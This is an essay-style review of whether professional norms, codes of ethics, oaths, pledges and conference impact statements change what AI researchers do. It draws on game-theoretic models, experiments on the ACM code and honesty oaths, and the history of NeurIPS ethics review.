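# Professional norms and public risk reports as ways to change what AI researchers do

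## What professional norms are and how they might change what AI researchers do

A professional norm is an expectation that members of an occupation share about how they should act. Members uphold it by approving of colleagues who follow it and disapproving of those who don't. For example, doctors expect each other to keep patients' secrets, and scientists expect each other to show how they reached a result. Research on artificial intelligence (AI) also has professional norms. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) lists shared public benchmarks, reproducibility checklists, the release of code and data, and peer review.

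Those norms mostly concern whether a result is sound. AI research has much less settled custom about whether a researcher should take on a project, publish it, or work for a particular employer. Professional bodies, campaigners and researchers have tried to create some, using several tools. A code of ethics is a professional body's written statement of what its members owe the public, clients and colleagues. A pledge is a public promise by a named person or organisation to do or refuse something specific. A risk report is a published document describing the dangers of AI in general or of the author's own system. Student groups study the risks before their members have settled on a career. Advocacy covers direct appeals to researchers or their employers, such as open letters, protests and one-to-one conversations.

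### Norms, laws, policies and convictions

Nobody can enact a norm the way a legislature passes a law or a company writes a policy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011) cites Muldoon's argument that norms are a difficult tool of regulation because there is no simple way to change one on purpose. Courts can punish people who break a law, and a company can dismiss staff who ignore its policy, though the policy no longer applies to a researcher who moves to another company.

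A norm also differs from a private conviction. On the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri's account, people follow a social norm because they prefer to conform as long as they believe that others behave that way (an empirical expectation) and that others think one ought to (a normative expectation). A researcher who keeps a dangerous piece of code to herself is following a norm if she would publish it on learning that everyone else publishes, but she is acting on conviction if she would keep it to herself whatever her colleagues did.

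The distinction matters for changing conduct because people are often wrong about what their peers think. In a 1972 survey described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, every landlord interviewed was willing to rent to an unmarried couple, but they guessed that only half of other landlords would be. A 1969 study found that discriminatory behaviour depended mainly on what people believed society expected of them, and less on what they personally thought right. So persuading many researchers in private, one at a time, may not change what they do if each still thinks the others disagree. When researchers already agree without knowing it, a pledge that lists its signatories can change what they do by showing them that they agree.

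### Intrinsic and extrinsic measures

In *On the promotion of safe and socially beneficial artificial intelligence*, Baum (2017) divided the ways of influencing AI researchers into two types. Extrinsic measures, such as regulations, institutional rules and funding conditions, are constraints or incentives that apply whether or not researchers agree with the aim. They generally rest on the assumption that researchers would otherwise choose differently, so they need some way to check compliance and punish violations. Intrinsic measures are meant to make researchers want to build safe and beneficial systems.

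Baum borrows most of his examples of intrinsic measures from social psychology and environmental campaigning. Advocates can cultivate a social norm within AI communities that beneficial design is part of the job, or attach a stigma to harmful work. They can also send the message through people whom researchers already respect, and frame it so that beneficial AI sounds attractive. Schneier on Security's *Scientists Need a Positive Vision for AI* (2025) uses this framing when it appeals to scientists and engineers to steer the technology towards good uses instead of resigning themselves to harm.

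The two types interact, because researchers react to a rule and their reaction can decide whether it works. Baum's example of a good reaction is the law that dog owners must clean up after their dogs, which most owners obey even though the authorities rarely enforce it. Some people think a constitutional ban on burning the American flag would have the opposite effect and lead to more burnt flags, since burning one would become a protest against the ban. By the same reasoning, a rule against publishing certain AI methods would need little policing if researchers saw it as ordinary caution, but might provoke deliberate leaks if they saw it as censorship.

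This is an argument by analogy. Baum noted that there was little earlier research on promoting beneficial AI, and the flag example is a guess about a ban that doesn't exist. The two types also overlap. A colleague's contempt can hurt someone who thinks the norm is silly, which makes it an extrinsic penalty for that person, but that penalty exists only where enough other colleagues believe in the norm.

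### Why AI research is unlike medicine

Medicine is the usual model for a profession that polices itself, and writers on AI ethics have relied heavily on it. By 2019 at least 84 initiatives had published ethical principles for AI, and many had converged on something close to the four classic principles of medical ethics. Mittelstadt (2019), in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI*, argued that the resemblance is misleading because the principles work in medicine thanks to institutions that AI development lacks.

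Doctors share an aim, the health of the patient, and owe the patient a fiduciary duty, meaning a legal duty to put that person's interests first. AI developers have no equivalent to the patient. They may never meet the people their systems affect, and staff at private companies owe their main duty to shareholders. Doctors also inherit centuries of argument about what a good doctor does, whereas AI developers come from many disciplines with different habits. Hospitals have ethics committees, precedents and review boards to help turn principles into decisions, but AI companies have had no method with a comparable record. For example, a developer who has promised to be "fair" still has to choose among several incompatible meanings of fairness.

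The last difference is in sanctions, and it probably matters most for whether a norm can hold. A medical board can stop a doctor from practising by taking away their licence, but almost nowhere does a software engineer need one. The two largest professional associations in computing, the ACM and the IEEE, can expel members, but those members can keep working. Mittelstadt cites a meta-analysis across occupations which found that simply having a code made no detectable difference to unethical behaviour. Codes had an effect only where organisations built them into their culture and actively enforced them. This fits with an experiment which found that the ACM's code had little effect on software engineers' decisions.

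Medicine's own record is also mixed. Mittelstadt points out that several of its firmest research rules came after atrocities and scandals that long-standing norms had not prevented, including Nazi experiments on prisoners and the Tuskegee syphilis study. The comparison with medicine is also partly out of date, because the European Union has since passed its AI Act. However, the act puts duties on companies and does not license individual researchers.

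The Berkman Klein Center's *The Role of Professional Norms in AI Governance* (2019) summarises a milder verdict by Urs Gasser and Carolyn Schmitt. They accept that professional norms can play only a limited part in governing AI, but see them as a bottom-up source of ideas for other ways of holding developers to account.

### The social dilemma

Strümke, Slavkovik and Madai (2021) argue in *The social dilemma in artificial intelligence development* that incentives can keep developers from following a code even when most of them agree with it. In a social dilemma, society would do best if everyone behaved in a certain way, but each individual would lose so much by doing so that they refrain. Their example is a team building a tool to guide hiring decisions. The developers notice that the tool discriminates against minorities and that fixing this would make it perform worse. They tell management,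 which dismisses the concern or threatens to replace them. Developers with similar problems had approached Strümke, Slavkovik and Madai at conferences to ask whether they should risk their jobs.

Some invented numbers make the argument easier to inspect. Ana and Ben both work on the hiring tool, and their profession has a code against shipping a tool that discriminates. Each can follow the code, by refusing to ship until the company fixes the tool, or ignore it. If both refuse, the company has nobody to ship the tool, so it pays for the repair, and each gets a payoff of 6. If only Ana refuses, the company replaces her and ships anyway. She gets 1, and Ben, who is promoted, gets 8. If neither refuses, they keep their jobs, gain no advantage over each other, and have to live with what they shipped, so each gets 3.

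Ana does not know whether Ben will follow the code, but she is 2 better off ignoring it either way. If Ben follows it, she gets 8 by ignoring it and 6 by following it. If Ben ignores it, she gets 3 by ignoring it and 1 by following it. Ben can reason the same way, so both ignore the code and get 3, when both could have had 6 by following it. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Publishing the code did not change their choices because it did not change the payoffs.

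Other researchers might also think less of anyone who ships such a tool, which would make it harder for that person to find collaborators or the next job. The table gives Ana's payoff for reputational penalties of different sizes.

| Ana | Ben | No cost | Cost of 1 | Cost of 3 | Cost of 3, only if Ben follows |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows | Follows | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Ignores | Follows | 8 | 7 | 5 | 5 |
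| Follows | Ignores | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Ignores | Ignores | 3 | 2 | 0 | 3 |

A penalty of 1 for ignoring the code doesn't change Ana's choice, because she still does better by ignoring it whether or not Ben follows it. With a penalty of 3, she does better by following it, by 6 to 5 if Ben follows it too and by 1 to 0 if he doesn't. The break-even penalty is 2. The penalty has to be larger if some breaches stay secret. If only half are discovered, a penalty of 3 averages 1.5, and Ana again does better by ignoring the code. A penalty of 3 works only if the chance of discovery is above two thirds.

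The last column is perhaps the most realistic. People who ship discriminatory tools themselves are in no position to look down on Ana for doing the same, so suppose that she faces disapproval for ignoring the code only if Ben follows it. Her best choice is then to do whatever Ben does. Both following the code and both ignoring it are stable outcomes, and which one they reach depends on what each expects the other to do, which Bicchieri calls an empirical expectation. If Ana thinks Ben will follow with probability *p*, following is worth 6*p* + 1(1 − *p*), or 1 + 5*p*, and ignoring is worth 5*p* + 3(1 − *p*), or 3 + 2*p*. Following is better once *p* is above two thirds. A campaign that raised *p* from 20% to 60% would therefore not change conduct, but a further rise to 70% would flip the outcome.

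Navaie treats the adoption of a proposed code for AI safety research as a coordination problem in which whoever adopts first is at a disadvantage. Independent checking currently appears to be rare. In a pilot sample of ten papers on AI alignment, none cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external adversarial test of its central claim, but ten papers coded by one person are weak evidence about a field.

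*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) offers evidence on whether people behave as the table predicts. Pairs of participants played a race lasting at least five rounds. In each round, a player chose Safe development, which moved them one step, or Unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more immediately. Unsafe choices also raised the player's own risk of a setback if they won or tied, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group. The researchers had predicted that a higher maximum would make people play safer, but they found no difference between the 60% and 90% groups. Players' general attitude to risk did not predict their choices either.

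Players were more likely to play Unsafe if their opponent had done so in the previous round. In the main regressions, which covered 338 participants, an opponent's Unsafe move multiplied the odds of an Unsafe reply by about 1.9 at the model's baseline. Players who were behind also tended to play Unsafe more, but this result is less certain because it was statistically significant in only one of the two fullest models. The researchers looked for these patterns after their original predictions had failed, and the game was stylised, so I would not rely on the exact figures.

 

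Still, they fit the last column of the table better than the column before it, because raising the personal penalty had little detectable effect, while the other player's actions mattered a lot.

Strümke and colleagues point out that companies face a dilemma too, since a firm that slows down for ethical reasons may lose ground to one that doesn't. Bad publicity could help counter this pressure. *Can Media Act as a Soft Regulator of Safe AI Development?* (Correia da Fonseca, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) models developers who choose whether to build safe products and users who can consult the media before adopting them. Let *b* be what a developer gains from each adoption, *c* the extra cost of safety, and *q* the chance that the media judge a product correctly. If all users follow careful media, safety is worthwhile for developers in the model when (2*q* − 1)*b* is greater than *c*. With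 *b* at 10 and reports that are right 90% of the time, a developer will pay up to 8 for safety. At 60% the figure falls to 2, and at 50%, where reports are no better than chance, it is zero. In the simulations, cooperation also collapsed when good information cost users too much.

The model contains no data on real developers, but the paper that presents it cites a real case. After the news site Vox exposed contract clauses that barred departing OpenAI employees from criticising the company, OpenAI dropped them. Mittelstadt cautions that reputational risk matters only while the public remembers.

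Strümke and colleagues favour a more drastic remedy, a compulsory licence for everyone who develops medium- or high-risk AI. A company could not easily replace a developer who refused, because any licensed replacement would be bound by the same code, and a developer who did the work anyway could lose their licence. Both the protection and the penalty are necessary. Suppose the law only protected Ana from dismissal, so that refusing alone was worth 4 to her instead of 1. She would then refuse if Ben shipped (4 against 3), but if Ben refused she would still do better by shipping (8 against 6). Strümke and colleagues concede that professional codes may matter less than they believe, and that nobody can test the idea on whole societies in a controlled trial. It is also unclear who would count as an AI developer. Without a licence, a refusal puts pressure on an employer mainly when the person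 refusing is hard to replace.

### Five kinds of outcome

An attempt to influence researchers can change several things, and evidence about one of them is often weak evidence about the next. It helps to keep five apart:

1. Belief: what a researcher thinks is true or right, such as how likely she considers a serious accident.
2. Stated intention: what she says she will do, for instance by signing a pledge to refuse certain work.
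3. Wording: what she writes, such as a new paragraph on social consequences at the end of a paper.
4. Own work: which project, method, release or employer she actually chooses.
5. Employer's decision: what her company or laboratory does, for instance when it cancels a contract or delays a release.

A researcher's conduct begins at the fourth step, and the steps need not come in order. A conference can change the wording of thousands of papers with one new rule without changing their authors' beliefs, and a company may drop a project because of newspaper coverage even though its staff didn't object to the project.

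Psychologists have measured the gap between intention and action most thoroughly for exercise. *Beyond the cross‐section* (Jekauc, Voelkle and colleagues, 2025) cites a meta-analysis in which 46% of the people who intended to be physically active failed to follow through. *Understanding the intention-behavior gap*, a review, reports that when experiments deliberately change people's intentions, medium-to-large changes in intention come with only small-to-medium changes in behaviour. There is no good reason to apply the 46% figure to AI researchers, because turning down a job is rarer than going for a run and a bigger sacrifice, and people presumably think about it harder. But the studies do show that a signature or a survey answer should not be counted as a career change.

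### Counterfactual and selection effects

A campaign may get credit for a difference in conduct that it did little to cause. Suppose that 100 computer science students sign a pledge never to work for a certain arms manufacturer, and 100 of their classmates decline. Two years later, 5 of the signers and 20 of the others work there. But most of the signers already disliked the arms trade, and only 8 of them would have joined the company if nobody had circulated the pledge. The counterfactual effect of the pledge, the difference between what happened and what would have happened without it, is therefore 3 people. The other 12 people in the 15-person gap between the groups are a selection effect, which comes from differences between the students who chose to sign and those who didn't.

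In practice, nobody can observe the 8 directly. A researcher could estimate it by offering the pledge to some classes at random and comparing all the students in those classes, including those who didn't sign, with students in the other classes. In this example, that would mean comparing 25 recruits out of 200 students with 28 out of 200, a difference far too small to distinguish from chance. Comparing with earlier years is easier, but then a change in the job market can be mistaken for an effect of the pledge. And if the manufacturer fills the three empty posts with other graduates, the pledge has changed three people's careers but not the company's work.

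## The ACM code of ethics and experiments on codes and oaths

The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) has had a code of ethics since 1972. The 1992 version consisted of 24 "imperatives". The association next revised the code in 2018, citing advances in computing and its spread through society (ACM, 2018). An international task force drafted the new text, and the association invited open discussion and surveyed its members on the third draft.

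The general principles of the 2018 code require computing professionals to contribute to society and human well-being, avoid harm, be honest, avoid discriminating, respect other people's creative work, and protect privacy and confidential information. Other sections cover the quality of professional work, the duties of leaders, and compliance with the code. The preamble puts the public good first but leaves professionals to work out what that requires in a given case. For example, a researcher who finds a new way to break into computers could cite the duty to avoid harm as a reason to keep it secret, or the duty to contribute to society as a reason to publish it so that others can defend themselves.

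### How ACM enforces the code

Members agree to follow the code when they join. Under ACM's procedure as of August 2022, a complaint about a member normally had to arrive within 180 days of the alleged violation. The chair of the ethics committee could dismiss it or start an inquiry. If a member contested the chair's recommendation, the case went to the ACM Council or, if both sides agreed, a panel of three Council members. In a full hearing, three quarters of all Council members had to agree that a violation had probably occurred and agree on the response. Sanctions ranged from a letter of admonishment, through bans on attending conferences or publishing in ACM journals, to expulsion.

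ACM rarely gets that far. Communications of the ACM, the association's magazine, reported in an article about a draft disclosure policy that ACM had received 5 to 10 complaints a year under the code since 2018. Only 2 to 5 of them fell within the code's scope and came with enough evidence to investigate. ACM also received about 100 complaints a year about publications, such as plagiarism complaints, of which about 35 were actionable. These averages don't show how many complaints, if any, concerned a harmful product. Because the association keeps most proceedings confidential, other members seldom learn of a punishment that might deter them. One exception was in June 2021, when the Council voted unanimously to revoke a computer engineering professor's membership for repeated violations, according to *Upholding ACM's Principles* in Communications of the ACM.

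The association can also decline a complaint if another organisation has a more substantial interest in the dispute, or if the matter is already in court. Many disputes between a developer and an employer over what to ship would probably meet one of these conditions. So for a developer like Ana, who is deciding whether to ship a discriminatory hiring tool, the formal penalty for ignoring the code is small and unlikely. If the code changes her decision, it probably does so by persuading her or by giving her something to cite.

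### The 2018 experiment

McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018), in *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, tested whether the ACM code persuades people. They recruited 63 students from a third-year software engineering course in exchange for extra credit, and paid a survey company to find 105 American developers with at least five years' experience. Participants imagined that they had just joined a fictional company as lead developer. About half, chosen at random, read that strong ethical standards were the backbone of the company's culture. The rest read that the ACM code was the backbone, and saw a short version of the code with a link to the full text.

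Everyone then responded to 11 vignettes, each a short description of a dilemma with two possible actions and an "unsure" option. The researchers adapted seven from questions that developers had posted on an online forum and four from an earlier study of business students. Among the forum dilemmas, they favored those that had divided people in a pilot, because participants don't need a code to make an obvious choice.

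One vignette resembled a real dispute, in which an engineer at the self-driving car company Waymo took code home and soon afterwards left for Uber, a competitor. Participants could download data to a personal hard drive and work at home, or stay late at the office. Among the 49 professionals who saw the code of ethics, 5 (10%) chose the hard drive, 3 were unsure and 41 chose to stay late. Among the 56 who did not see it, 6 (11%) chose the hard drive, 3 were unsure and 47 chose to stay late. Only one student in either group would have taken the data home. The code had little room to improve these choices, since almost everyone already made the cautious one.

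Answers had more room for improvement in a vignette that resembled the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which the company sold diesel cars with software that kept pollution within legal limits only when it detected an inspection. Of the 105 professionals, 42 said they would build such software: 21 of the 49 who had seen the code of ethics (43%) and 21 of the 56 who had not (38%).

The researchers found no statistically significant difference on any of the 11 vignettes, among either students or professionals. The student result did not change when they excluded two students who had neither opened the full code nor spent at least 30 seconds on the page with the short version.

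### How much the null result rules out

The experiment was too small to detect a modest effect. It compared groups of 49 and 56 professionals. If half of the control group chose a given option on a single vignette, the code would have had to change that share by about 26 percentage points for the researchers to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect. Their correction for testing many vignettes raises that threshold further. To detect a 4-point change with the same reliability, they would have needed about 2,400 people in each group.

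The published counts do contain one large gap, on a question about intellectual property: 71% of the professionals who had seen the code chose one of the two actions, compared with 50% of those who hadn't. Tested alone, that gap would be significant, with a *p*-value of about 0.025. But 11 vignettes and two samples make 22 comparisons, and if these were independent, chance would produce at least one gap that unlikely in about 43% of such experiments. The students showed no similar gap on the same question (45% and 47%), so the professionals' gap is probably noise.

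The control group had also read that their new company cared about ethics. The experiment therefore compared the code with a general reminder, and both may have made people more careful. It also tested only a single reading of the code, minutes before the questions. A code that students discuss for a term, or that a team consults whenever it plans a release, could have a different effect.

Participants also only reported what they would do. McNamara and colleagues chose this method partly because software researchers in their pilot interviews seemed uncomfortable discussing their own ethical decisions. Someone who refuses to write cheating software at work might lose their job, a risk they don't face when answering a questionnaire. Still, if a code can't change people's answers even when they risk nothing, it seems unlikely that reading it would be enough to change what they do when their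 job is at risk.

Stories of real scandals are a possible alternative to a code of ethics. After the vignettes, 19 of the 63 students mentioned the Volkswagen scandal, and none of them had agreed to build the test-evading software. Of the other 44, 12 had. It Will Never Work in Theory (2022), a site that summarises software engineering research, suggested using such stories as lessons. But students were not randomly assigned to know about Volkswagen, so the difference may be a selection effect, with those who already cared about this kind of misconduct being the ones who remembered the story. Only one professional mentioned the scandal, too few to test this explanation.

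### Codes and ethics training in companies

Research on corporate codes gives mixed results. McNamara and colleagues cite six earlier studies in which people made fewer unethical decisions in simulated situations when a code was present, and two that found no significant effect. McNamara and colleagues adapted their own method from one of those two, the study of business students. They also cite a study of computer misuse, such as writing viruses or breaking into systems. It found that codes had little effect on information systems staff, and that how readily people denied responsibility for the consequences mattered more.

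Finance offers better evidence about conduct, because American regulators keep records of misconduct by investment advisers. Zach Kowaleski and colleagues compared advisers with similar employers, locations and experience who had taken a qualifying exam before or after its ethics content was reduced. According to Wealth Professional, those who took the older version were a quarter less likely to commit misconduct such as fraud or theft. Insurance Journal's *Can Ethics Be Taught?* (2019) reported that they were also more likely to leave firms where misconduct was common, and that the same pattern appeared inside the bank Wells Fargo during its fake accounts scandal. People who had already committed misconduct, or had worked in the industry for years, responded least or not at all.

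Advisers left their employers, which is equivalent to a change in researchers' "own work". The finding also suggests teaching people early. But exam candidates have to study the material and pass in order to practise, whereas participants in the ACM experiment only had to glance at a page. A Dutch field experiment found no significant effect from an ethics programme for bank staff who were already in their jobs. According to Erasmus University Rotterdam, half of about a hundred branches discussed ethical dilemmas in their weekly meetings, while mystery shoppers checked the advice that staff gave to customers.

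Defenders of codes can reply that a code can work without changing its readers' minds, either through punishment or by strengthening the position of someone who already wants to refuse. Anderson, Johnson and colleagues, writing about ACM's 1992 code, note that professional associations historically paired a code with a review board to deter misconduct. McNamara and colleagues themselves list among a code's benefits that it gives developers a reason to decline unethical work. A developer who cites a code can present her refusal as ordinary professional practice instead of a personal objection. A questionnaire whose scenarios don't include a manager could not detect this effect.

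The argument from punishment is weak in ACM's case because it investigates so few complaints. The argument about dissenters is more plausible, but ACM can offer them only limited support. Its rules forbid members to retaliate against people who report violations in good faith, but a code that only individual employees have accepted does not bind their company. At Volkswagen, software engineers raised objections with management but did not take them to the authorities. To test the argument about dissenters, someone would have to compare developers who cite a code when they refuse with developers who refuse without citing one, and record both whether the developer kept her job and whether the company changed its plans.

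### Oaths for AI developers

An oath adds a personal promise to a list of principles. In January 2018, Brad Smith and Harry Shum of Microsoft suggested in *The Future Computed* that a Hippocratic oath for programmers could make sense. Two months later Oren Etzioni, then head of the Allen Institute for AI, published a draft oath for AI practitioners, adapted from a modern version of the Hippocratic oath. It included promises to respect privacy and to consider how one's work affects fairness. Neither proposal included a body to hear complaints or a plan to follow up the people who took the oath, so the useful evidence on oaths comes from elsewhere.

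*I Solemnly Swear I'm Up To Good* (Zickfeld, Ścigała and colleagues, 2024; later published in *Nature Human Behaviour*) reports the largest experiment, which tested 21 honesty oaths on 21,506 people in Britain and the United States. Participants earned money in a sorting task, then reported their income and paid a 35% tax on the amount they reported. The tax went to the Red Cross, and participants could pay less by underreporting. Some took no oath. The others ticked a box beside an oath or typed it out, either before the sorting task or just before reporting their income.

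On average, participants reported 82.3% of their income without an oath and 86.2% with one. The difference of 3.9 percentage points is 0.09 standard deviations, which is very small by the usual conventions. After correction for multiple comparisons, 10 of the 21 oaths had a significant effect.

| Oath | Income reported | Participants who under-reported |
|---|---|---|
| None | 82.3% | 31.3% |
| Basic promise to give honest information | 85.0% | 27.5% |
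| Promise to report income from this task honestly | 89.7% | 18.5% |
| Promise that misreporting is forbidden and one will be honest | 89.4% | 21.5% |
| Promise made "to earn the trust of my fellow citizens" | 82.7% | 28.8% |

The most effective oath named the exact behaviour at issue. Appeals to trust, empathy or the participant's own good character had little effect. However, none of the more elaborate oaths was reliably better than the basic one after the researchers corrected for the number of comparisons. People were slightly more honest when they took the oath immediately before reporting (87.4%) than when they took it before the sorting task (85.0%). The experts who helped choose the oaths could not predict which would work best.

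The two results are compatible because Zickfeld and colleagues compared oaths against no mention of honesty, whereas McNamara and colleagues compared a code against another ethical message. If a code had an effect as small as the average oath's, McNamara and colleagues' experiment would almost certainly have been too small to detect it. The tax experiment cannot show how much of the improvement came from the promise, because no group read the same words without committing to them.

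Results from smaller studies vary. In *Can We Commit Future Managers to Honesty?*, a truth-telling oath lowered the share of dishonest messages in a laboratory game from 56% to 41%, though the evidence for the overall drop was weak (*p* = 0.07 on a one-sided test). *Commitment to honesty oaths decreases dishonesty* reports a small average benefit across several studies (0.13 standard deviations), but in one of them the oath made people less honest. Zickfeld and colleagues note that field studies of tax evasion, exam cheating and insurance fraud have had mixed or null results.

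### The Dutch bankers' oath

After the financial crisis, the Dutch government required senior bankers to swear an oath from 2013, and extended the requirement to all bank employees in 2015. They promise, among other things, to put the customer's interests at the centre when weighing them against those of the bank and society. Unlike the proposed oaths for AI developers, this one came with penalties. The chairman of the Dutch banking association said in an interview carried by the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette (2014) that violators could face fines, suspension or blacklisting. Yet DutchNews' *Bankers must uphold oath of integrity, says finance minister* (2016) cited research in which two thirds of the financial staff who had sworn the oath did not feel bound by it.

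Weitzel and Kirchler (2022), in *The Banker's Oath And Financial Advice*, tested whether reminding bankers of their oath affected what they did. They sent 51 trained auditors, posing as customers, to 201 branches of two banks. Each auditor said they wanted to borrow €8,000 for a car but also had €12,000 in savings with no particular purpose. The customer would normally do better to use the savings, while the bank would earn more from a loan. In a random third of the visits, the auditor first mentioned having heard of the bankers' oath and asked what it was for. In another third, the auditor complained that their own bank cared more about profits than clients, and asked how this one protected its clients' interests.

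With no reminder, 31 of 67 advisers (46.3%) recommended the loan more strongly than the savings. After a question about the oath, 20 of 67 (29.9%) did, a statistically significant drop. After a question about clients' interests, 24 of 67 (35.8%) did, which was not significantly different from the result with no reminder. Weitzel and Kirchler conclude that mentioning the oath does more than draw attention to the customer. Their results support this only weakly, because the two kinds of reminder differed by just four advisers, a gap that chance could easily produce.

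The reminder also had no significant effect on how strongly advisers favoured the loan on average. The main change was an increase in neutral advice, from 4.5% of visits to 17.9%. Although every adviser had already sworn the oath, nearly half put the loan first when the customer did not mention it. The study cannot show whether swearing the oath made any difference, because it included no advisers who had not sworn it.

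### From bank counters to research decisions

None of these experiments observed a researcher choosing a project or deciding whether to publish. In the tax game, participants knew the honest answer and only had to give it. A researcher with a new and possibly dangerous method may want to avoid harm but not know whether publication would cause it. An oath cannot supply that judgement, but it might be more useful when the facts are clear and researchers are tempted to hide them, such as when a model has failed a safety test.

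For those cases, the evidence favours a specific promise made close to the decision over a general vow at graduation. Just before a model's release, a researcher could sign a statement that the accompanying report includes every safety test the model failed. The NeurIPS code of ethics at least applies when researchers submit a paper, and the 2018 pledge against autonomous weapons names a specific kind of work to refuse. But typing a sentence before reporting a small sum is much easier than delaying a product or giving up a publication, so the tax game's percentages are a poor guide to how many researchers would keep such a promise.

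The bank visits suggest that outsiders can help by asking about a promise at the right moment. A journal editor, customer or new colleague could ask a researcher how a release fits the code she has accepted. But what such a question brings to mind depends on the profession's norms. In an experiment reported in Swissinfo's *Banking industry 'promotes dishonest behaviour'*, bankers behaved less honestly after experimenters prompted them to think about their profession, while people from other industries did not. If AI researchers mostly associate their profession with publishing first, reminding them of their profession could make them less cautious.

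## Impact statements and ethics review at AI conferences

Machine learning researchers publish much of their leading work at three annual conferences: NeurIPS (the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems), ICML (the International Conference on Machine Learning) and ICLR (the International Conference on Learning Representations). Several peer reviewers score and comment on each paper. Authors can reply, and reviewers can then change their scores before the organisers decide. Acceptance helps researchers get jobs and funding, so authors have a strong reason to do what reviewers ask. A conference can also reach far more people than the ACM does by investigating a few complaints each year. NeurIPS received over 9,000 submissions in 2020.

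By the time conference reviewers see a paper, the researchers have usually chosen the problem, collected the data and run most of the experiments. *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements* (Prunkl, Ashurst and colleagues, 2021) contrasts this with institutional review boards, which usually have to approve research on human subjects before it starts, and with funding bodies, which can ask about social effects before they pay for a project. If a conference rejects a paper, the researchers can also send it to another one, where different reviewers may not share the original concern.

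Reviewers also need to agree on what counts as wrong. Prunkl and colleagues describe a 2015 submission to SIGCOMM, a computer networking conference. To study internet censorship, the researchers had made the browsers of thousands of people around the world test whether websites were accessible, without those people's knowledge or consent. After long debates, the programme committee published the paper with a note about the ethical controversy at the top.

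### From a required statement to a checklist

In 2018 Brent Hecht and other computer scientists proposed that peer reviewers should expect authors to discuss the harm their work might do as well as the good. NeurIPS took up the idea in 2020 and required every paper to include an impact statement on the possible social consequences of the work, though researchers who submitted very theoretical papers could write that this did not apply to them.

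Prunkl and colleagues discuss how requiring impact statements might change research. Authors who had to describe a possible harm might look for ways to prevent it or choose a different direction, and policymakers would get earlier warning. Over time, a generation of researchers might get used to considering consequences when planning their work. But authors might also come to see ethics as a box to tick at the end of a project, or feel falsely reassured once they had written a paragraph about it.

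The organisers were unclear about the consequences of a bad statement. They told authors in an FAQ that they would not reject a paper solely because of its statement. But they warned in their call for papers that they might reject papers for ethical reasons, as Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos pointed out in *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements* (2021).

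Reviewers could also flag a paper for ethical concerns. According to Prunkl and colleagues, the organisers passed 13 flagged papers with strong technical reviews to ethics advisers. They rejected four and accepted seven on condition that the authors revised the impact statement or removed problematic data sets. Any authors told to remove a data set had to change the research itself to be published.

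The requirement lasted one year. *AI Ethics Statements* (Ashurst, Hine and colleagues, 2021) reports that the next organisers reviewed it, using a survey of authors, and concluded that authors wanted more guidance and more freedom in how they discussed the subject. The organisers replaced the compulsory statement with a checklist on reproducibility, research ethics and social impact, which asked authors whether they had discussed any potential negative effects.

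NeurIPS also issued ethics guidelines in 2021 and gave its ethics reviewers a larger role. *Examining Responsibility and Deliberation in AI Impact Statements and Ethics Reviews* (Liu, Nanayakkara et al.) reports that the conference could now reject a paper on ethical grounds alone, which it could not do in 2020. The four rejections in 2020 may therefore have had other causes as well. NeurIPS used the new power once in 2021. The organisers described the process as "educational, not prohibitive".

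Other venues copied parts of the system. ACL Rolling Review, which organises peer review for conferences on language technology, based its checklist largely on the one from NeurIPS. ICML later went back to a separate impact statement, but authors with little to say could satisfy the rule by pasting in two sentences that ICML provided. Jessica Hullman, a co-author of two studies of NeurIPS statements, quotes them in a 2024 blog post, *A suggestion on how to improve the broader impacts statement requirement*. Authors could write that their work had many potential consequences, "none which we feel must be specifically highlighted here". ICML warned them to think before using this text, because the statement would be visible if a reviewer later flagged the paper.

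### The NeurIPS rules in 2026

NeurIPS still requires authors to complete the checklist and still doesn't require a separate section on social impact. In its handbook, NeurIPS (2026) tells reviewers that a "no" on the checklist is typically not a reason to reject a paper, and that they should generally reward authors who are open about limitations and possible harms.

The handbook also contains the NeurIPS code of ethics, which is more specific than the ACM's. Researchers must pay crowdworkers at least the local minimum wage and follow their institution's procedures for research on people. They should also stop using data sets that the creators have withdrawn, except to audit or criticise them. The code also covers the possible consequences of research. NeurIPS does not accept research whose primary goal is to make weapons more lethal, and it prohibits the circulation of work that facilitates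 illegal activity. For many other dangers, such as discrimination or fraud, authors only have to consider or comment on the risk.

If a reviewer or area chair (who oversees the reviews of a group of papers) suspects a violation, they can flag the paper. Ethics reviewers then write comments for the authors and the ordinary reviewers, but they cannot reject papers. The program chairs, who run the selection process, can reject a paper on ethical grounds in extreme cases, however good the science is. Penalties for violating the code can include loss of a paper's published status and sanctions at future conferences. In its call for ethics reviewers, NeurIPS (2026) describes the review as neither disciplinary nor punitive. When it has rejected papers for gross violations, it has given the authors guidance and invited them to resubmit.

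A statistics paper by Xu, Liu and Sutherland (2026), *Bet Imaginatively, not Historically in Independent-Data Sequential Testing*, is an example of how researchers fill in the checklist. They propose a way to test a hypothesis repeatedly as data come in, without raising the risk of a false positive. When asked whether the paper discusses both positive and negative social impacts, they answered "No", explained that the introduction briefly mentions a benefit, and added, "We did not address any negative societal impacts." They answered "Yes" when asked whether their research conforms to the code of ethics in every respect, and their justification was a single sentence saying that it does.

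Under the guidelines, authors who answer "No" should explain why the paper does not address social impact, and Xu and colleagues gave no reason. However, the guidelines also say that many papers will be foundational research with no direct path to harm, and a general statistical test is a good example. An answer like theirs takes perhaps a minute to write, and nobody can tell from it how much thought they gave to the question.

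### What the early studies measured

Most authors seem to have spent little time on the 2020 NeurIPS impact statement. Abuhamad and Rheault (2020), in *Like a Researcher Stating Broader Impact For the Very First Time*, surveyed 50 researchers, of whom about 37 had submitted a paper to NeurIPS. The vast majority of these submitters spent less than two hours on the statement, and more than three quarters believed it had played no part in the decision on their paper. One respondent wrote, "If I liked writing fiction I would be writing novels." Others thought the exercise was valuable because it forced researchers to reflect. Abuhamad and Rheault recruited respondents through email lists, Slack channels and social media, so people with strong views were probably more likely to answer.

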